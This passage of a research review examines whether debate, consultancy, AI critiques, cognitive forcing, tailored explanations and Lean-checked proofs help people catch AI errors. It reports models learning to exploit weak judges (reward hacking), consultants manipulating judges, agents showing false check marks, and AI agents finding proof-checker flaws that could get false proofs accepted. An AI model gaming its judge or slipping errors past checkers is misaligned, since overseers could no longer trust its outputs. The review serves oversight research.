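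Participants who read both arguments reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, but the test of whether the arguments improved accuracy was not significant. They were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), though this analysis was exploratory. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and this caution was not significantly greater when the model was wrong. The arguments may therefore have done more to make participants less willing to accept the model's answers than to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

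Participants in the second study had more time and could use outside sources. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and supporting argument, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer, such as looking up a particular Lojban word.

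The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In a secondary analysis, people who had them moved slightly less towards the right answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be productive, so better ones might have helped.

After their research, both groups became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, with people finding support for some of the AI's claims and taking it as support for the conclusion. That is plausible, but online sources may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A large group that did the same research without seeing the AI's answer would help separate the two explanations.

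Only ten people worked without the AI, and the researchers did not assign them at random. They averaged 73%, so seeing the model's case had no obvious effect on average accuracy. But their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 in the group that saw GPT-4's answers without suggestions. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's case, and two scored below 60%. Someone who accepted every AI answer would score exactly 75%, so the narrow spread around 74% among people who saw the AI's case suggests that many of them accepted nearly every answer. The model's case may have helped weak judges and held back strong ones, but a group of ten is too small to establish this.

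### Debate and consultancy with human judges

The initial experiments on debate, published in 2022, found that short debates failed to make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) later ran experiments in which human or AI experts could read a story that the judge could not. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, both found that judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate.

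Debate can easily outperform consultancy in this comparison, because a judge always hears the right side argued in a debate, while a randomly assigned consultant argues for it only half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore consider consultancy with random assignment a weak baseline.

Splitting the results by whether the consultant was right is more informative. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played either the consultant or both debaters, with sources to cite, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. There were 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debates. The table applies the signal detection formulas to the judges' answers before and after each session. In a debate, accepting the wrong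 side means rejecting the right one, so c is always zero.

| | Right side accepted | Wrong side accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 61.9% | 39.1% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| After consultancy | 83.9% | 62.6% | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| Before debate | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.67 | 0 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 29.9% | 1.05 | 0 |

The consultant made judges over 20 percentage points more likely to accept its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, the share of judges with the right answer fell from 61% to 37%. Consultancy barely changed judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Debate improved that ability, but the benefit was uneven. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, it was 4.7 points higher, which was not statistically significant.

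Carro and colleagues' own experiment used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics such as mirror-image molecules. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. Confidence rose in both groups, but it rose more in the consultant group, from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though that group's accuracy had not improved.

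The debate group had started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final accuracies differed by 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24. People who began with a mistaken general view of the topic were right only 44% of the time after a debate. These results support debate but don't establish how large its advantage is.

Another experiment, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025), found no benefit from debate. People checked sentences written by Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. Some people saw two of its full analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They were about as accurate as without help, whether or not the fact-checker had judged the sentence correctly. The researchers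 suggest that people may have ignored the arguments. The debate had a single round and no questions, so people had to compare two long analyses by themselves.

### What each method rewards

A method that helps a judge today could still be a poor source of training rewards. The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, which measures how much better it pays a model to be truthful, compares the following protocols:

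| Protocol | What the judge sees | What earns the model a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | Nothing from the model | Agreeing with what the judge already believes |
| Propaganda | One argument for one answer | Writing a persuasive argument |
| Consultancy | An argument, with questions and replies | Staying persuasive under questioning |
| Debate | Arguments from two opposing models | Being more persuasive than the opponent |

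Debate gave the true answer the largest advantage. Propaganda, a simplified version of ordinary training on human approval, did no better than the naive judge. Consultancy did worse, apparently because the exchange gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge.

The judge was GPT-4o mini, with no human participants, and the 100 questions came from school mathematics. But the human verdicts in Rahman and colleagues' study give the same order, at least for the three protocols they cover. Suppose a model were rewarded whenever the judge ended up agreeing with it. If it said nothing, being right would raise its chance of reward by about 23 percentage points, because judges already leaned towards the truth. With consultancy that advantage would be 21 points, and with debate 40. The figures for silence and consultancy are too close to rank with confidence, but there is no sign that consultancy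 strengthened the incentive to be right.

Researchers have begun to use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged the answers. The first model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it had no opponent, but when a critic argued against it, the judge kept its accuracy throughout training. The critic could also learn to exploit the judge unless the researchers constrained it. It is unknown whether human judges would stay as accurate.

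### Critiques and false alarms

The case for critiques is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more flaws in a model's answers when they could read critiques written by a model. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from those critiques.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested whether a model's critiques help people find bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. They also reported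 more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. A critic's detection rate therefore depends partly on how readily it reports problems, as a human checker's does.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". After reading its critiques, contractors marked down 24% of the answers it flagged. A second reviewer without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This is encouraging, but invented flaws in the critiques may have persuaded some of the contractors.

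That worry also applies to experts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess AI-written reviews of research papers. In some comments, the scientists admit they have no expertise in the analysis in question but still call the AI's criticism valid or reasonable. Readers can accept a plausible but mistaken criticism for the same reasons they can accept a plausible wrong answer.

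Newer critics can still miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers. The friendly paragraph about nine points also omits information, so a critic should see the script as well as the summary. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when several systems review the same paper.

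False alarms matter more when errors are rare. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 outputs. At those rates, an expert would catch about 9 of the 20 errors and object to 98 correct outputs. Only one objection in twelve would be justified, and a busy reviewer might soon stop taking objections seriously.

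### Which findings carry over from decision aid

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's one-sided arguments made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at judging it. The pattern was nearly the same in Rahman and colleagues' consultancy results, though their judges could question the AI and read its sources. This is a reason to expect that a model's persuasive case for its own answer will make people more likely to accept its errors.

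Seeing alternatives probably helps here too, but less reliably. Arguments on both sides seemed to help with exam questions, the hard questions in Recchia and colleagues' first study, and COVID-19 claims, but they did not help DeepMind's fact-checkers. To benefit, a judge has to be able to follow the disagreement and recognise which objection matters.

Higher stakes, by contrast, may help little when the judge lacks expertise. In the maze tasks, a bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance because people could check the path if they tried. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, a later wave of participants earned $15 for each correct answer, yet those who saw GPT-4's case without suggestions scored 74% in both waves. The waves differed in other ways, but the result fits the cost-benefit account, which predicts that higher stakes help little when effort is unlikely to reveal the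 error.

Improvements in accuracy carry over least, since people can achieve them just by following an assistant that is usually right. Even when a person and a model together outperform either alone, the person's own knowledge may explain the gain. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which this happened and found that, on factual questions, the people who talked to the model least did best. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models become able to answer every question their judges can.

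Stronger models may also make every oversight method less reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

### When the raw output is too hard to check

Raw output is often too long to read, so hiding the model's case and showing the judge only that output may not solve these problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's record listed every action, with screenshots and summaries. When 12 people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten got the wrong answer. Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

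In a second study, another 12 people checked finished tasks with shorter displays. They identified 39% of the wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not balanced across displays, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong result often said the process had looked reasonable.

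The researchers then built a fuller display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants caught errors faster with it, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271. But going by the reported averages, they caught 13 of 24 errors with either display. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). The display took its check marks from the agent's own reasoning, so readers saw a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

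Being able to test the work directly is not enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't run the check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Similarly, the charity manager could run the script a dozen times and get nine points every time.

Jain and colleagues also tested showing people evidence selected by the same unsure fact-checker, without its conclusion. When people saw only search results and quotations, they judged 79.3% of sentences correctly where the AI had been right, compared with 71.3% unaided. Where the AI had been wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% unaided. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI had been right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it had been wrong.

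Once the raters had practised, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full analysis with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate overall. Practised raters may already have known how to find the evidence themselves. The manager doesn't have that skill, so seeing "200 rows" and "140 rows" side by side could still help her, provided whoever selects the evidence realises those are the numbers to show.

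## Experiments on ways of presenting explanations that keep errors visible

A useful display has to improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Printing "probably wrong" above every answer would raise the error detection rate, but people would also reject more right answers. Few experiments on displays meant to keep errors visible report how well people tell the two apart, though readers can sometimes estimate it from the published figures.

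### Showing part of the solution

If a full explanation makes people complacent, a partial one might make them think. The 2025 paper *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this idea on two tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

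People relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and less still with a full explanation. This suggests that less explanation is not always safer. Full explanations more likely helped because readers can check a route or a spelling directly, so removing part of the explanation removes part of the evidence. They are unlikely to have helped by making people more cautious in general, since full explanations more often make people readier to accept an answer. A full explanation of a medical diagnosis might not have the same advantage.

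### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in three of every 12 scored questions.

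Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer on their own first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

| | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Ordinary designs | 56% | 8% | 64% |
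| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the ordinary and forcing designs. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so we can estimate from the published averages that people accepted about 72% of its correct suggestions with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. At those rates, d′, which measures how well people told correct suggestions from incorrect ones, rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. If forcing had only made people more cautious, they would have accepted about 57% of the correct suggestions. Forcing therefore seems to have helped people tell the two apart, as well as making them accept fewer suggestions. These estimates are approximate because the published averages come from separate statistical models.

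The remaining harm was large. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI picked the right ingredient almost twice as often as people in the forcing groups.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of ingredient from 8% to 29% among people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 9% to 26% among the others. The first group had a larger lead when the answer also had to include the best replacement. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people with a high need for cognition, but their results only partly support this, because both groups became better at avoiding the AI's mistake.

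Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, describes a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites evidence that forcing can make people defer to AI more.

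The questions people are asked to consider may matter more than the interruption itself. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered how changing a key step would affect the result, some did both exercises, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both exercises seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants nevertheless thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful.

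A 30-second wait would give the charity manager time to think but wouldn't show her where to look. Asking her which pupils the average leaves out would lead her towards the 60 who left. But somebody has to think of that question, and a model that rates the deletion as harmless may not generate it.

### Matching the explanation to the reader's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used tailoring to help the checker. It started from the observation that people make different mistakes at different levels of trust. Doctors who disagreed with an AI's diagnosis switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

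Their system chooses an explanation according to the reader's latest trust rating:

1. The reader answers a question alone.
2. The AI shows its answer and its confidence. If the reader's last trust rating was 4 or lower out of 10, the AI adds a short argument for its answer. If the rating was 9 or 10, it adds one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Otherwise it adds nothing.
3. The reader makes a final decision.
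4. The reader learns the right answer and rates the AI again.

A supporting argument gives readers who distrust the AI a reason to reconsider an answer they might otherwise dismiss. Readers who trust the AI may accept its answer too quickly, so a counter-argument gives them something specific to check. For example, when the AI diagnosed laryngitis, the counter-argument was that the patient's pain was in the right tonsil, which might suggest tonsillitis.

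The researchers tested the two kinds of argument separately and then together, on laypeople answering science questions and on doctors making diagnoses. Their main measure, *total inappropriate reliance*, adds the share of the AI's right answers that people rejected to the share of its wrong answers that they accepted, counting only cases where they first disagreed with the AI. Supporting arguments reduced it by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high.

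A change in bias alone would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. But the 38% reduction is larger than any reduction in wrongly rejected answers, which ranged from 13% to 31%. So in at least one experiment, supporting arguments must also have made distrustful readers accept fewer wrong answers. The same reasoning applies to counter-arguments, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23%. In those cases, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

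A further experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. At moments of low or high trust, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 16.5 percentage points without the adapted arguments and by 31.8 points with them. Part of that gain could come from correcting extreme caution and extreme trust, because moving the threshold for accepting answers nearer the middle widens the gap even when d′ stays the same. A rough calculation suggests this alone would have widened the gap to only about 20 points.

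The language model's counter-arguments also contained real evidence. The model worked through each question ten times and gave its most common answer. If any attempts reached the other answer, the counter-argument came from one of them. Readers therefore saw a counter-argument only when the ten attempts had not all reached the same answer, which is a reasonable sign of a possible mistake.

Timing also mattered, since doctors' decisions got worse when they saw supporting arguments on every case. Some of the benefit at high trust may come from slowing people down, because a compulsory ten-second pause with no argument also reduced overreliance.

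The method would be hard to use elsewhere. Participants rated their trust after every question, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behaviour worked poorly. Participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas the charity manager may never find out whether the nine points were real, so her trust might depend mostly on how pleasant the earlier answers were. The method could also be misused. Giving doubters more arguments helps only if their doubts are mistaken, but a system built to win agreement would do so even when the doubts were justified.

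### Warning people about errors

A warning takes much less work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to imagine they were doctors and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. In the first experiment, with 175 students, they told some that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no information. Emphasising the errors made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions.

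The AI was biased towards one kind of mistake, and people could pick up this bias and repeat the mistake later when they worked alone. A general warning reduced this effect in a second experiment. But in a third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

In the earlier rule for when people check, a warning raises p, the person's estimate of the chance of an error. That helped here because the students could easily compare the two colours themselves, but it would not help the manager read a script. General caution could also explain why the students followed fewer wrong suggestions. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Kim and Song in which people became less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after learning how well it performed, whether the information emphasised its accuracy or its errors. A warning may therefore be a reasonable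 addition to a display that exposes errors, but it is a weak substitute for one.

### Keeping the evidence beside the explanation

A designer can also leave the raw output in view and link each claim to the step it describes. The maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues did this with a highlighted path. In the charity's case, the words "pupils gained nine points" could link to the line that removes pupils without a final score, with the counts of 200 and 140 beside it.

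Some evidence suggests that people find this kind of structure useful. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which dividing a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made people better at verifying the output. *Criticality* presents a tool that finds evidence for each claim and marks that evidence as supporting, contradictory or neutral. In a study with 13 people, participants gave better reasons for their decisions with the tool than with ChatGPT 5 Pro. However, people can give better reasons without catching more errors.

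Links can also give false reassurance, as the agent's check marks seem to have done in the web-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. If the charity's model chose the links, it might link the nine points to the line of code that calculates the average, which contains no error. It would be safer for the computer to record every change in the number of rows as the script runs and display them all, whether or not the model flags them as important.

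### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics allows a more complete separation between checking an answer and understanding it. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in the Lean community blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

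They confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had already examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools found that its theorem matched Mathlib's exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

The proof could be certified without anyone having to find an explanation convincing. The statement ends by referring to future work that will explain the proof's ideas, so understanding could come after certification. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption of the result.

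Proof checkers can also contain errors. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. In principle, an AI could exploit such a flaw to get a false proof accepted, though Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an agent try this without being asked. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche, comes with a proof of consistency, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A second version of con-leche, written in another programming language, protects against faults in the software that runs the first. People still have to trust something, but a false proof would have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a flaw.

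People also have to decide whether the formal statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A natural-looking version in Lean also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone adds a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem becomes trivially true, and every checker will accept a correct proof of it.

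Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. One AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The post also examines 290 mathematics results that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees a paper and a checked proof side by side could easily assume that it does.

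A tailored explanation can therefore still mislead by misdescribing what the computer proved. Suppose a computer proved that the charity's script correctly calculates "the average gain among pupils with two test scores". The nine-point figure would pass this check, but the manager could judge one sentence instead of a script, and its wording might prompt her to ask about pupils with only one score. If the explanation shortened that sentence to "the average gain", she might not think to ask. Many other questions, including most medical diagnoses, have no formal statement that a computer could prove.

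### A test with planted errors

An organisation can measure whether its own explanations hide errors by planting some. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how language models ask clarifying questions, used a simple version in which each participant received one response that followed the instructions and two that each broke one of them. A test of explanation styles could work like this:

1. Collect tasks with known answers and plant one realistic error in the raw output for half of them, such as a line that deletes pupils.
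2. Have the AI write each explanation from that output, so that it can mention or omit the error as it would in normal use.
3. Randomly assign a style to each reader and task: the raw output alone, a tailored explanation alone, or the two together.
4. Ask readers to accept or reject each answer, and to point to the error if they reject it.

Calculating discrimination and bias requires showing readers correct answers as well as wrong ones. Asking readers where the error is distinguishes those who found it from those who objected to something harmless. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, because the model may openly describe a strange line it didn't write. Including some of the model's own past mistakes would help. Readers will also be more alert if half the answers are wrong. Planting occasional errors in ordinary work is more realistic, but it takes longer, and someone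 has to remove the errors before anyone acts on them.

Suppose readers catch 60% of errors in the raw output, and the organisation wants to know whether a tailored explanation lowers this to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of wrong answers that readers must judge in each style is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

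This assumes the judgments are independent. If each reader judges five wrong answers, and judgments by the same reader have a correlation of 0.1, the number of wrong-answer judgments needed for each style rises by 40% to about 540. That means 108 readers for each style, each judging ten answers if half are wrong. Letting every reader see both styles on different tasks would usually reduce the number of readers needed.

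Many of the experiments on explanations are much smaller. The exam study by Palod and colleagues had about 100 wrong answers in each group. At that size, a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the judgments are independent, so a study could easily miss a ten-point fall.

Finding out why detection fell takes more data. Suppose readers of the raw output also accept 80% of right answers. If the tailored explanation only makes readers more willing to accept answers, they should accept about 86% of right answers as error detection falls to 50%. If they still accept 80%, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) has fallen from 1.10 to 0.84. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 890 judgments of right answers and 890 of wrong ones in each style, before allowing for correlation between judgments.
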